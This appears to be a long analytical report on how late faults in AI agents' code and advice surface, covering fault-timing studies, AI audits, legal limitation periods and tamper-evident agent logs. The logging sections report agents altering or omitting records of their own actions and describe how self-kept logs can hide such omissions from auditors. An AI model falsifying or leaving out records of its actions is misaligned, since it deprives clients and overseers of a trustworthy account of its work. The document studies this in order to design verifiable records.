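In one pair, a contributor changed how Pytest, a tool for testing Python programs, recognises a virtual environment. A virtual environment is a folder that holds a project's own copy of the packages it needs. The new code passed review. It looked for a marker file that Python's standard tool creates, but conda, another popular tool, didn't create it, so Pytest wrongly picked up test files belonging to installed packages. Users had reported the breakage by day 23, and a repair followed on day 25.

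The gaps end at the repair, so they overstate how long faults take to surface, though usually only slightly. In Django, a large web framework, the median time from report to repair was 5.3 days, but the 22% of bugs that took more than a month had a median of 121 days. The gaps come from project histories between 2021 and 2026, regardless of who wrote the code, so they can't show whether agents' faults stay hidden longer than people's.

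Patel and colleagues gave eleven models the first task from each pair without mentioning the fault. On average, the models completed 60.7% of the tasks, but only 14.8% of the tasks were completed without the fault. Claude Opus 5 had the highest share of fault-free completions, at 24.5%.

All eleven models failed a task that asked them to make a Python library run a user-supplied function before checking the order of some data fields, instead of after. Users often supplied a function that returns a generator, a sequence that a program can read only once. With the new order, the library read the generator twice and got nothing the second time. The eventual repair was one line that stored the sequence before using it.

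Once someone described a fault, five of the models fixed it in 91% of cases. Simple precautions also helped. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol to consider unstated edge cases raised its score from 18% to 32%. Having Claude Opus 5 review its finished work raised its score from 25% to 36%, but lowered the share of original tasks it completed from 78% to 68%. Stronger models have come out since, so current agents may do better.

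In 129 of the 212 pairs, the fault produced a wrong result without an error message, as the payroll rounding did. The models avoided only 12.5% of these silent faults, compared with 18.5% of faults that raised an error.

### A rough curve of surfacing times

The median and the mean are enough to sketch how many faults surface by a given date. A lognormal curve suits waiting times when most are short and a few are very long. Under this curve, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The median fixes its centre, and the ratio of the mean to the median fixes its width:

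centre = ln 88 = 4.48

width = √(2 × ln(158 / 88)) = 1.08

The share of faults that have surfaced by day *t* is then the chance that a random draw from a standard bell curve is below (ln *t* − 4.48) / 1.08.

| Time after delivery | Estimated share surfaced | What ends then in the payroll case |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 16% | |
| 90 days | 51% | |
| 180 days | 75% | The holdback |
| 1 year | 91% | The warranty |
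| 14 months | 93% | (The accountant finds the fault) |
| 2 years | 97.5% | |
| 4 years | 99.5% | The American sales limit |

These shares are rough estimates from the published median and mean, not figures from Patel and colleagues. The curve implies that one or two of the 212 gaps should exceed 1,215 days, which is close to the number in the data.

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) also provides independent support for the lognormal shape. It compared three curves for the timing of bug repairs in 17 other projects, fitting each curve to the first half of the repairs and using it to predict the second half. The lognormal came closest, with a prediction 3.9% too low, against 11.6% for a curve with a constant repair rate.

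### Why the data miss late faults

The estimate probably understates how long faults take to surface. Foresight-SWE includes only faults that someone noticed and repaired, so the faults that stay hidden longest are missing. Patel and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

The dates also distort the results, because both changes in a pair had to fall within the same five years. A fault that takes four years to surface is counted only if the project introduced it in the first year, while one that takes a month could have been introduced at almost any time. If projects accepted changes at a steady rate, correcting for this would raise the share of faults that surface after the first year from 9% to about 13%, counting only those that surface within four years.

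Longer records from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, also suggest that more faults surface late than the fitted curve predicts. *Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026) counted how often about 71,000 repairs made between 2018 and 2023 needed further repair. For every 1,000 of them, there were 64 further repairs within one year and 76 within two. About 16% of the two-year total therefore came in the second year, compared with 7% on the fitted curve. The rate of further repairs fell steeply with age, whereas the earlier holdback example assumed a constant rate.

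A second set of kernel data provides a test of the lognormal method. *Who Writes the Bugs?* (Qu, 2026) analysed 125,000 kernel bugs and found that they stayed hidden for 2.1 years on average. Race conditions, which are errors that depend on the exact timing of events, stayed hidden more than twice as long as other types. Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?* gives the median as 0.7 years and reports that 86.5% of the bugs came to light within five years. A lognormal curve with that median and mean would have predicted 91%, so the method missed about a third of the bugs that stayed hidden for more than five years (9% predicted against 13.5% observed).

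Even these figures depend on the sample. Pebblebed, which published Qu's analysis, first reported on 9,876 bugs that had stayed hidden for a mean of 2.8 years and a median of 1.0. Almost 20% had been hidden for five years or more.

Paina and colleagues examined the code of 20 projects as it stood on 1 January 2025 and found 2,457 bugs that maintainers repaired over the next 18 months. Extending the timing curves, they estimated that maintainers would repair 5,200 to 5,900 bugs in that code within five years and 7,200 to 9,400 within ten. The first 18 months therefore account for only a quarter to a third of the estimated ten-year total.

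This looks much slower than the Foresight-SWE estimate, partly because a snapshot of old code contains the bugs that earlier checks missed, just as a one-day survey of a hospital includes many long-stay patients. Foresight-SWE follows each fault from its introduction, so it includes the many that users notice in the first weeks. Its estimate fits a client taking delivery of new code, but the snapshot is a closer match for a client whose code still works after two years.

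The record also can't show how many bugs maintainers will never repair. The constant-rate and lognormal curves both fit the observed period reasonably well, but with no time limit the first implies about 13,000 bugs in the 2025 code and the second about 748,000.

Ordinary clients may take longer to discover faults than any of these projects did. Pytest has many users, yet they took 23 days to report a fault that affected everyone who used conda. The payroll integration has one client, whose staff have no reason to read the code. I expect faults in custom software to surface later than the table suggests, and would treat 9% surfacing after the first year as a minimum.

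### Agents' code compared with people's

Several teams have tracked code after projects accepted it to see whether agents' code needs changing sooner than human-written code. They use two ideas from medical statistics, censoring and the hazard ratio.

A line of code is censored when observation ends before anyone changes it. If a project accepts a line in April and the study ends in May, the researchers know only that the line lasted at least a month. Counting it as permanent would overstate how long code lasts, and dropping it would understate it. Researchers usually count each line for as long as they observe it. Suppose a study starts with 100 lines, maintainers change 10 in the first month, and observation of another 30 then ends. In the second month, maintainers change 6 of the remaining 60. Each month, 90% of the observed lines lasted, so the estimated chance of a line lasting two months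 is 90% × 90%, or 81%.

A hazard ratio compares how quickly events happen in two groups, counting only members that have not yet had one. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If maintainers change 2% of the untouched human-written lines in a week and 3% of the untouched agent-written lines, the hazard ratio for that week is 1.5.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. It found no clear difference between the rates at which agents' and people's lines were changed for any reason (hazard ratio 1.11, plausible range 0.85 to 1.45). But agents' lines received corrective changes, mainly bug fixes, at a higher rate than people's (hazard ratio 1.49, plausible range 1.05 to 2.12). Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

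The gap between the two groups opened in the first weeks and then stayed roughly constant. This suggests that agents' code contained more faults, but not that those faults took longer to surface. A one-year study can't settle how long faults take to surface, because it would miss any that take two years. Xia and Miller also warn that some of the "human" code may have had unrecorded AI help, which would hide part of any difference. Projects that accepted more changes without review tended to have a larger maintenance burden from agents' code.

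By contrast, *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) found that people changed agents' lines later than human lines in the same projects, with a hazard ratio of 0.83. That result held only when every accepted change counted equally, whatever its size. The researchers explain this weighting with an example of 100 changes. One adds 10,000 lines that someone soon reformats, and the other 99 add ten lines each that nobody touches. In that example, 91% of the code is short-lived when counted by line, but 1% when counted by change.

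To test how much such choices matter, the same team ran 88 versions of the analysis on the same code in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026). The versions differed in, for example, how lines were tracked and whether code was compared within a project or across projects. For agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, the choices changed the size of the result but almost never its direction.

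The result for Devin, Cognition's autonomous agent, depended on the choices made in the analysis. When every line counted as independent evidence, 15 of the 22 versions that compared code across projects found that maintainers changed Devin's code sooner. But one commit can rewrite thousands of lines in a project, so those lines are closer to one observation than to thousands. When the team allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 versions still found a difference, no more than chance would produce. None of the comparisons within projects found one.

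Rahman and colleagues also found that Xia and Miller's result on corrective changes depends on how researchers identify repairs. Simple keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels. In their earlier work, a search for "auth" had matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their changes, so routine edits looked like security work. Labels from language models agreed with human labels about as well as human labelers agreed with each other.

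The most direct evidence that agents' code needs more repair than people's comes from a study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues describe. It found that the odds of a verified repair within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's. I think agents' code probably needs somewhat more repair, but there is no good evidence yet that its faults surface later.

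Some of the problems stay in the code. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran scanning tools on about 302,600 changes made with AI coding assistants and tracked 464,900 of the issues those changes introduced. In the latest version of each project, 22.7% of the issues remained. The share hardly depended on age:

| Age of the issue | Share still in the code |
|---|---|
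| Under 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 22.8% |

Maintainers may deal with most issues quickly and leave the rest alone. They fixed one carelessly written error handler within hours, but took 42 days to remove an undefined variable that would crash a program. A network request with no time limit, which Devin added in December 2024, was still in the code when the study ended.

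The 22.7% is not a failure rate, however, because 89.3% of the issues were code smells, patterns that make code harder to maintain but may never cause a failure. Liu and colleagues also counted an issue as gone if someone deleted the code around it, and they had no human code for comparison.

### Security flaws stay hidden for years

A security flaw usually does nothing until an attacker uses it, so ordinary users have no reason to complain. Older measurements found that such flaws typically went undetected for several years. GitHub's *Securing the world's software* (2021) put the typical time at 218 weeks, just over four years, followed by 4.4 weeks to a fix. GitHub warned that its method tended to overestimate the undetected time, because it counted every version that an official notice listed as possibly affected, even if the flaw first appeared in a later one.

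More recent work gives a similar range. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) found that the average time from a software package's first vulnerable release to its first repaired one was between 847 and 1,473 days, depending on the package system. These figures include the time to make the repair, which is usually short. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025) found a median of 34 days from a flaw's first public record to its fix.

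The newest figures are for the Linux kernel, where the median flaw behind a security fix was 3.1 to 3.4 years old from 2022 to 2025, according to Beale. That is several times the median age of kernel bugs of all kinds in Qu's data. The median for security flaws rose to 4.9 years in the first eleven months of 2026. More than half of the flaws fixed in that period were therefore older than the four years American sales law gives a buyer to sue after delivery.

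A repair can also contain a hidden fault. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) found that developers noticed most incomplete kernel fixes within 50 to 200 days. One spelling mistake in a fix lasted 1,564 days and let the system leak data.

### Whether AI audits shorten the wait

People began finding old flaws much faster in 2026, when AI tools were in wide use. Beale compared the number of repairs to kernel code more than six months old with the number expected from earlier years. The ratio was 1.2 in the last quarter of 2025, then 1.5, 2.5 and 3.9 in the first three quarters of 2026.

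The same pattern appears outside Linux. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) examined a decade of public vulnerability records and found that disclosures more than doubled in 2026. Reports of severe flaws that had survived for ten years or more became several times as frequent. The paper also describes Anthropic's April 2026 report that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws, almost always without human help.

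The median age of kernel flaws rose while the tools were getting faster because clearing a backlog adds old flaws to the statistics. Suppose a flaw from 2014 would have stayed hidden until 2030, and an AI audit finds it in 2026. The audit shortens the wait by four years, but it adds a twelve-year-old flaw to the 2026 statistics. If the audits continue, the ages should eventually fall as the old flaws run out. Beale says the data don't yet allow even a rough estimate of how many remain.

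Someone may also have known about an old flaw all along. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that attackers, brokers and government contractors have searched this kind of code for more than two decades. A flaw's age shows only how long it went without a public repair.

AI audits did less well in PROBE. Paina and colleagues asked agents to find bugs in the 20 projects, then counted how many of the 2,457 bugs that maintainers later fixed were among those the agents had found. A single agent told to audit a whole project found under 1%. When the team divided each project into small groups of files and had each group audited separately, the best configuration, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, found 20.8%. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), a narrower test limited to security flaws, reports that agents found 58 of 228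 flaws that Microsoft's updates fixed over the following nine months, or about 25%.

These results are compatible with the surge in old flaws, because a tool can find thousands of real faults and still miss four out of five of those that matter to a particular user. In PROBE, a panel of AI judges confirmed about 85% of the agents' findings as real bugs, but most were not bugs that maintainers later fixed. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs would remain unrepaired for at least a decade.

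The agents and the maintainers also tended to find different kinds of bugs. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up about 19% of the agents' findings and 10% of the maintainers' repairs. The agents were worse at finding missing support for some kinds of input, and bugs that appear only in a particular environment or when someone looks at the output. The payroll error is an arithmetic fault, so an audit would be more likely to find it than the Pytest fault, which appeared only under conda.

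An audit would still be an unreliable way to establish what the client should have known. The best PROBE configuration cost about $59 and returned an average of 414 reports per project. Repeated runs of the same model also give different results. With two of the models, only about 60% of the findings in one run appeared in another, and combining five runs of one model raised the share of the maintainers' bugs it found from 16% to 27%.

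AI audits are therefore probably bringing some faults to light sooner, especially security flaws in widely used code, while a large share of other faults stay hidden. People will audit the kernel without being asked, but nobody will audit a private payroll integration unless the client or the provider decides to, so the rounding error could still take 14 months to surface. Most of the data behind the fitted curve also predate the surge, so the curve may overestimate how long faults take to surface in code that someone audits regularly.

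## How late bad advice comes to light

Suppose the payroll provider's agent also tells the client, in March 2027, that its shift supervisors have no right to overtime pay. The client can check the payroll code by rerunning it on any shift and comparing the result with a hand calculation, but it can't check the advice this way. It could get a second opinion from a lawyer or another AI model. If the two opinions disagreed, the client might not know which was right until a regulator or a court decided.

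Some parts of the advice are easy to check, such as whether a statute the agent cites exists. The conclusion is harder to check because it may depend on how an official applies a rule or on what happens years later. Bad advice to leave a safe pension scheme can look clever for a decade if share prices rise, and good advice can lose money. A poor result therefore doesn't prove a fault the way a wrong payslip does.

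The loss from bad advice is usually financial, and the EU's product liability directive does not cover financial losses. The loss can also start much later than the mistake. If the supervisors were entitled to overtime, the client owes them wages that it should have paid anyway. Its loss from the advice is the penalties, interest and legal fees, which arise only once somebody complains.

### The events that expose bad advice

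An error in a tax return comes out if the tax authority audits it. The US Internal Revenue Service normally has three years from filing to demand more tax, or six if the return left out more than a quarter of the taxpayer's income.

A mistake in a will can stay hidden until someone dies. In 1999 a solicitor handed Alfred and Maureen Rawlings each other's wills, and each signed the wrong one. Nobody noticed when Maureen died in 2003, and the mistake emerged only after Alfred died in 2006, seven years after the signing. The dispute reached the UK Supreme Court as *Marley v Rawlings* (2014).

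A badly drafted contract clause matters only if the parties have a dispute, so many are never noticed. Two Canadian companies, Rogers and Aliant, signed a contract over utility poles in 2002 and began arguing in 2005 about whether a comma let Aliant end it early.

Pension advice has better data. The Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between British financial firms and their customers without a court case. The FCA's *Financial Advice Market Review* (2016), from the regulator of those firms, the Financial Conduct Authority, includes the ombudsman's count of complaints about advice given more than fifteen years earlier. These are some of the figures for financial advisers in 2014–15:

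| Product | All complaints | Over fifteen years old | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage endowments (savings plans meant to repay a home loan) | 134 | 104 | 78% |
| Transfers out of workplace pensions | 71 | 32 | 45% |
| Personal pensions | 146 | 27 | 18% |
| Term life insurance | 151 | 10 | 7% |
| Portfolio management | 294 | 3 | 1% |

These shares don't measure how long a typical fault takes to surface. If advisers have stopped selling a product, every new complaint about it concerns old advice, which explains much of the endowment figure. The ombudsman's staff also often relied on customers' memories to date the advice. Still, the gap between pension transfers and portfolio management is too wide to be an accident. A customer with a managed portfolio gets regular valuations, while someone who left a workplace pension may not compare the income it would have paid with the income from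 its replacement until retirement.

Old complaints about pension transfers were nearly as likely to succeed as newer ones. Over the three years to 2014–15, the ombudsman upheld about 62% of those more than fifteen years old and 67% of the rest.

### When the clock starts for human advisers

Courts have used four starting points for the time limit on suing professionals. New York counts from the mistake. In *McCoy v. Feinman* (2002), a lawyer had left a survivor's pension out of a 1987 divorce settlement. The omission did no visible harm until the client's former husband died in 1994. She sued in 1996, and the state's highest court held that she was years too late because the time limit had started at the divorce.

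In malpractice cases over tax work, California has started the time limit for suing at the client's first actual loss. In *International Engine Parts v. Feddersen* (1995), an accounting firm failed to file certain tax documents for a client, and the state supreme court held that the time limit began when the tax authority assessed the extra tax. Until then, the client faced only the possibility of a loss.

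The same court had adopted a discovery rule for lawyers in *Neel v. Magana, Olney, Levy, Cathcart & Gelfand* (1971). People hire a professional because they can't do the work themselves, so they usually can't spot the professional's mistakes either.

The doctrine of continuous representation pauses the time limit for suing an adviser while the adviser keeps working on the same matter. In *Shumsky v. Eisenstein* (2001), a New York lawyer missed the deadline for suing a home inspector in March 1994 and didn't tell his clients. They sued him in December 1997, about nine months after the three-year limit would normally have ended. The court let the case proceed because the clients had reasonably believed he was still handling their claim against the inspector. Without this rule, clients would have to sue their own lawyer in the middle of a case, and the lawyer would lose the chance to fix the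 mistake.

The overtime advice shows how far apart these rules are. Suppose that the provider keeps working on the overtime question until June 2029, a regulator writes to the client in February 2031, and the regulator imposes a penalty that September. With a three-year limit, which is what New York gives, the client's time would end on these dates:

| The clock starts | Starting date | Last date to sue |
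|---|---|---|
| When the adviser makes the mistake | March 2027 | March 2030 |
| When work on the matter ends | June 2029 | June 2032 |
| When the client should know of the harm | February 2031 | February 2034 |
| When the client first suffers a loss | September 2031 | September 2034 |

Only the first rule bars the claim before the client has heard of any problem. The last rule can give the client even more time than the discovery rule, though a court might treat the legal fees for answering the regulator as the first loss and move the date back to early 2031.

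California has combined all four ideas in its rule for lawyers since 1977. A client has one year from discovering the mistake or four years from the mistake itself to sue, whichever ends first, but both periods pause while the client has suffered no actual injury and while the lawyer is still working on the matter. If a lawyer had given the overtime advice, the client would have until some time in 2032 to sue.

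### A single chatbot exchange

Suppose the client asks a chatbot about overtime once, acts on the answer and never raises the subject again. Continuous representation wouldn't help that client. A monthly subscription keeps the account open, but nobody is still working on the overtime problem, and the court in *McCoy* required both sides to understand that the matter needed further work. A client that brings the same problem back to an agent every month, in a project that holds all the earlier documents, would have a better argument.

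Starting the clock at the first loss would be hard on the provider, which doesn't know when, or whether, any of its millions of users lost money. Starting it at the exchange would be simple because the log is time-stamped, but anyone who asked about a pension or a will would face the same result as in *McCoy*.

I think a discovery rule with an outer limit fits best. The user can't judge the answer, which was the reason for the rule in *Neel*, and the outer limit can run from the exact minute of the exchange. The provider could argue, as it might when code is easy to audit, that a reasonable user would have found the mistake straight away, because chatbots tell users to check important answers. But a user can know that chatbots sometimes make mistakes without knowing that this answer is wrong. The clients in *Neel* could also have paid for a second opinion, and the court didn't expect them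 to.

### The British argument over a final date

For about two decades, British financial advisers have asked for a final deadline on complaints about their advice. Under the FCA's rules, a customer must go to the ombudsman within six years of the event or, if later, within three years of when they knew or should have known they had cause to complain. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Time limits for businesses* confirms that the courts' fifteen-year limit doesn't apply. Bad pension advice to a 35-year-old can therefore lead to a complaint thirty years later.

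Advisers said this open-ended liability made their firms hard to sell and put off investors. They also had to keep old files. According to Professional Adviser's *RDR*, the previous regulator, the Financial Services Authority, estimated that keeping records for fifteen years instead of thirty would save an average firm about £3,000 a year. The Authority still refused to limit the liability because it could not show that the benefit to advisers outweighed the harm to consumers.

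The FCA came to the same conclusion in 2016. It found that a fifteen-year limit would have barred an average of 216 complaints a year against independent advisers, of which the ombudsman upheld about 64. The FCA argued that a limit would do little for firms and could seriously harm the few customers it shut out. Advisers could use the same figures to argue that a limit would cost consumers little in total. The FCA also considered a limit that would end with the term of each product, but rejected it as too complicated for so few cases.

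In July 2025 the government reopened the question and proposed an absolute limit of ten years from the act or omission. Its *Review of the Financial Ombudsman Service* confirmed the plan in March 2026. The FCA will be able to make exceptions, probably for long-term products such as pensions. This is close to the variable limit it rejected ten years earlier, but the regulator would list the exceptions, so the ombudsman wouldn't have to work out each product's term.

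According to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *UK Financial Ombudsman Service reforms*, many had expected the government to copy the courts' fifteen-year limit. A customer shut out of the ombudsman after ten years might still be able to sue, but would have to bear the cost and risk of a court case. MoneySavingExpert (2026), a consumer website, opposed the ten-year limit and complained that neither the FCA nor the ombudsman had published any estimate of what consumers would lose. Panayi's *FOS ten-year limit sparks adviser concerns over complaint exceptions* reports that advisers welcomed the certainty but worried about the exceptions. Both sides are right to care about the exceptions, because so many old complaints are about pensions.

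The limit is not yet law. The UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) shows that the bill went from the House of Lords to the Commons in September and was still there in late November. In *King's Speech 2026* (2026), Deloitte expects no effect on firms before 2028. The same rules would apply to any authorised firm that uses an AI agent to advise British consumers on pensions.

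### AI advice with known dates

No study seems to have measured how long wrong advice from AI takes to surface. A few well-known cases have dates:

| Case | Wrong answer used or published | Error noticed | By whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A New York lawyer's brief in *Mata v. Avianca* cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented | 1 March 2023 | 15 March 2023 | The airline's lawyers, who couldn't find the cases |
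| Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying | November 2022 | By February 2023 | The airline, when he claimed the discount |
| New York City's chatbot gave businesses wrong answers about the law | From October 2023 | March 2024 | Reporters at *The Markup* |
| Deloitte Australia gave the government a report with invented references | July 2025 | August 2025 | An academic who knew the field |

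Deloitte charged about A$440,000 to review the computer system that Australia uses to penalise welfare recipients. Its report cited works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October 2025 Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used a language model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The errors came to light after only about a month because the government had published the report. If it hadn't, the references might have gone unchecked for years.

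Suits over harmful chatbot conversations also tend to involve harm that appears quickly. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, found his conversations with ChatGPT after his death and sued OpenAI that August. In March 2026 an American arm of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI over legal help that ChatGPT had allegedly given to a woman trying to reopen a disability claim she had already settled. The insurer knew of the problem as soon as it had to answer her court filings.

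We can infer little from these short delays about the errors that matter most here, because in every case in the table somebody could check the answer straight away and had a reason to. ChatGPT became public only in November 2022, so its oldest advice is four years old. Most people who have used it to write a will are still alive, and most who asked it about a pension have not retired, so very little of any bad advice it gave them would have come to light yet.

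### One wrong answer, thousands of clients

One model can give the same wrong advice to many clients. New York City's chatbot, for example, wrongly told several reporters from *The Markup* that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers.

Suppose 10,000 clients a year ask whether their supervisors are entitled to overtime, and a wrong answer costs each client $5,000. If separate human advisers each get it wrong 1% of the time, about 100 clients lose about $500,000 in total, and the total almost always falls between $350,000 and $650,000. Now suppose all 10,000 ask one model, which each year has a 1% chance of having the rule wrong. The average loss is the same, but in 99 years out of 100 nobody loses anything, and in the other year the loss is $50 million.

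Real models fall somewhere in between, because their answers vary with the wording of the question. People also make the same mistakes when they follow the same sales script. In 2014–15, 92% of the complaints against banks about events more than fifteen years old concerned payment protection insurance, which British banks had sold to borrowers on a huge scale. The UK government now plans to let the FCA pause complaints that may be part of such a mass event and send them back to the firms to settle under a single scheme.

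When a model gives many clients the same wrong answer, legal time limits can also lead to different results for clients with the same loss, depending on when they asked. Suppose the model gives the wrong answer about overtime from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030, and a court ruling exposes the error in January 2032. If each client has three years from the advice to sue, everyone who asked in 2027 or 2028 is too late, while everyone who asked in 2030 can still sue.

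Under a discovery rule, the clock would start for most of the 40,000 clients at about the same time, when news of the ruling spread. The provider would face up to $200 million in claims within three years, but there would be much less argument about when each client should have known. The provider could remove almost all doubt about the date by searching its logs and writing to everyone who had received the wrong answer. That would start the clock for all of them, but it would also alert them that they might have a claim.

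## Whether a late failure can still be traced to the agent

Supporters of an early end to liability say that courts can't decide late claims fairly once the evidence has disappeared. Opponents reply that this is a problem for construction, where concrete covers the work. They argue that a computer can record every instruction an agent receives and every edit it makes, and that the record can last for decades. But providers decide whether to keep these records, and the law rarely requires them to.

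Losing the record also does more damage when an agent did the work, because the agent can't testify about the job eight years later, as even a foreman with a poor memory of it could. If someone asked the same model today why it rounded the shifts up, its answer would only be a plausible guess.

### What a late claim has to show

A client that sues years later needs evidence on four points, and it usually holds only some of that evidence itself. In the payroll case, the evidence would be divided like this:

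| What the client has to show | Evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent and model version did the work | The provider's job record | The provider |
| What instructions the agent received | The specification and messages, and the provider's own standing instructions to the agent | Both sides, except that only the provider has the standing instructions |
| What the agent did | The delivered code, and the log of the agent's steps and tests | The client has the code, the provider has the log |
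| What others changed afterwards | The history of the code since delivery | The client |

The payroll client could win a contract claim without much help from the provider's log. The rounding is in code the client holds, so the client mainly has to show that the line was there at delivery and that nobody had asked for it. The log matters more in a negligence claim, which turns on how carefully the provider worked. When the agent gave advice, the log may be the only evidence of what it said. If neither side kept the answer about overtime, the client can't prove what the answer was.

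The provider's obvious defence is that the client's staff broke the code later. People do make most of the later changes to agents' code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* found that they made 88.6% of the changes to code from agents working under a developer's supervision and 85.7% of the changes to Devin's code. Devin's changes to its own code came a median of 2.8 days after the project accepted the code. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that agents did about 17% of the maintenance on files they created. By month 14, the client's staff would probably have made most of the edits to the payroll integration.

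This is easier to establish for code than for a building. Programmers normally keep code in a version-control system such as Git, which stores every change with its date and author, so the history would show whether the rounding line dates from delivery. The history can be falsified, because Git accepts any author name a user enters and the owner can rewrite old entries. But Git also calculates a fingerprint of each version, and if both sides record it at acceptance, neither can later pass off a different version as the one delivered.

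### Six months of logs, ten years of documents

The EU's AI Act requires record-keeping only for systems it classes as high-risk. These must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless data protection law requires otherwise. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* gives the same six-month minimum for firms that use the systems.

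The six-month minimum for keeping logs is shorter than the four years American sales law gives a buyer to sue, or the 15-year English repose period for negligence. About a quarter of code faults surface after six months, according to the curve fitted earlier. A payroll provider that kept its log for only the minimum period could delete it eight months before the accountant found the rounding error.

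The Act sets a much longer period for technical documentation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 18*, providers must keep it for ten years after the system reaches the market, and each EU country must decide how it stays available if a provider goes bankrupt or closes. Ten years would cover most claims, but the documents describe the system and the provider's quality controls, so they might show how the provider tested its agent but not what the payroll client had asked for. The provider is also required to keep them only for national authorities, not for its clients.

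None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. A system that reaches the market before the date that applies to it is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

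Most agent work will probably stay outside the rules even then. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists sorting job applications, scoring exams, credit decisions and managing workers among its high-risk uses. An agent that allocates shifts may well be covered, but one that writes payroll software probably isn't. For ordinary code and advice, the contract therefore determines how long logs are kept, and if it doesn't mention them, the provider chooses.

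### Records that reveal tampering

A log helps the client only if the client can trust that nobody edited it after the complaint arrived. Developers have also reported agents altering records of their own actions. Engineers protect logs with hashes, signatures and independent storage. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and it changes if even one character of the data changes. A signature, made with a secret key, shows who issued a record. Independent storage means that someone the provider doesn't control holds a copy of the log or its hash.

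Zhang (2026) argues in *Right to History* that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what AI agents do on their computers, and presents PunkGo, a program that keeps one. The agent submits each action to PunkGo, which checks that the agent has permission and adds an entry to the log.

PunkGo arranges the entries' hashes in a tree. If the log has four entries, A to D, PunkGo hashes each one, then combines the hashes of A and B into one hash and those of C and D into another. It then combines those two into a single hash, called the root. To prove that C is in the log, the provider shows C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. Anyone can recalculate the root from these, and if someone has changed C, the result won't match the original root.

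The proofs stay small as the log grows. For one entry among 10,000, the proof needs 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. A payroll provider could show a court the instruction about rounding and prove that it came from the original log, without revealing the other 9,999 entries. In one of Zhang's tests, someone bypassed PunkGo and altered the third of five entries directly in storage, and that entry's proof then failed. Recording an action took about a thousandth of a second.

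The tree doesn't protect against the owner of the machine, who can stop the program, edit an entry and rebuild everything above it. Zhang acknowledges this and suggests publishing the root or giving it to a trusted third party. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise warns that a log the operator keeps still requires trust in the operator. *NovaFabric* (2026) adds signatures and a trusted timestamp to its records of agents' sessions. For a one-off job, a simpler solution is for the client to take the root, or the whole log, at delivery. If the provider later produced a log with a different root, the client would know that someone had changed the log.

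### Entries that the agent never made

Hashes and signatures protect what is in the log, but they can't show what the agent left out. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes another tamper-evident log, states that it doesn't aim for completeness. PunkGo has a related weakness because it records what the agent reports, whether or not the report is true.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a firm's document agent keeps a signed log that passes every check and lists three emails with attachments. The firm's mail server, however, shows four sent from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have used the same account, and the signed log isn't enough to tell which.

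Zhao also proves, for a simplified model, that an operator's own records can never establish that an agent always followed a rule. If every action in a log complies, the agent might have done nothing else, or it might have broken the rule once and left that action out. The log would be the same either way, so an auditor couldn't tell which happened. In an experiment that Zhao cites, a hash-protected log kept by the agent's own software exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software exposed all of them.

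Agents' work often leaves records with other parties automatically. The client's code repository shows what arrived and when, and a bank records each payment. The agent's private testing is harder to check. It matters in the payroll case because a careful provider would have tried a shift that ended at 5:07. The client could ask the agent to run its tests on a server the client controls, which would create a second record of which shifts the agent tried.

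### When the old model is gone

Suppose the surviving log shows that the client asked for hours "in tenths". The provider says this meant rounding each shift up to the next tenth of an hour, or six minutes, which adds three minutes a shift on average and 15 minutes over a five-day week. The client says any competent agent would have rounded to the nearest tenth. To test whether the wording caused the fault, an expert could give the same model the same job 100 times with the phrase and 100 times without it. If the model rounds up 60 times with the phrase and only twice without it, the phrase is the likely cause.

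The test needs the old model, and models don't stay available for long. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to a retired model fail, and customers get at least 60 days' notice. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025 and retired it on 30 November 2026, 14 months later. If that model had written the payroll integration on its first day, it would have been retired at about the time the accountant noticed the error. OpenAI gives six months' notice for its generally available models, and will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release.

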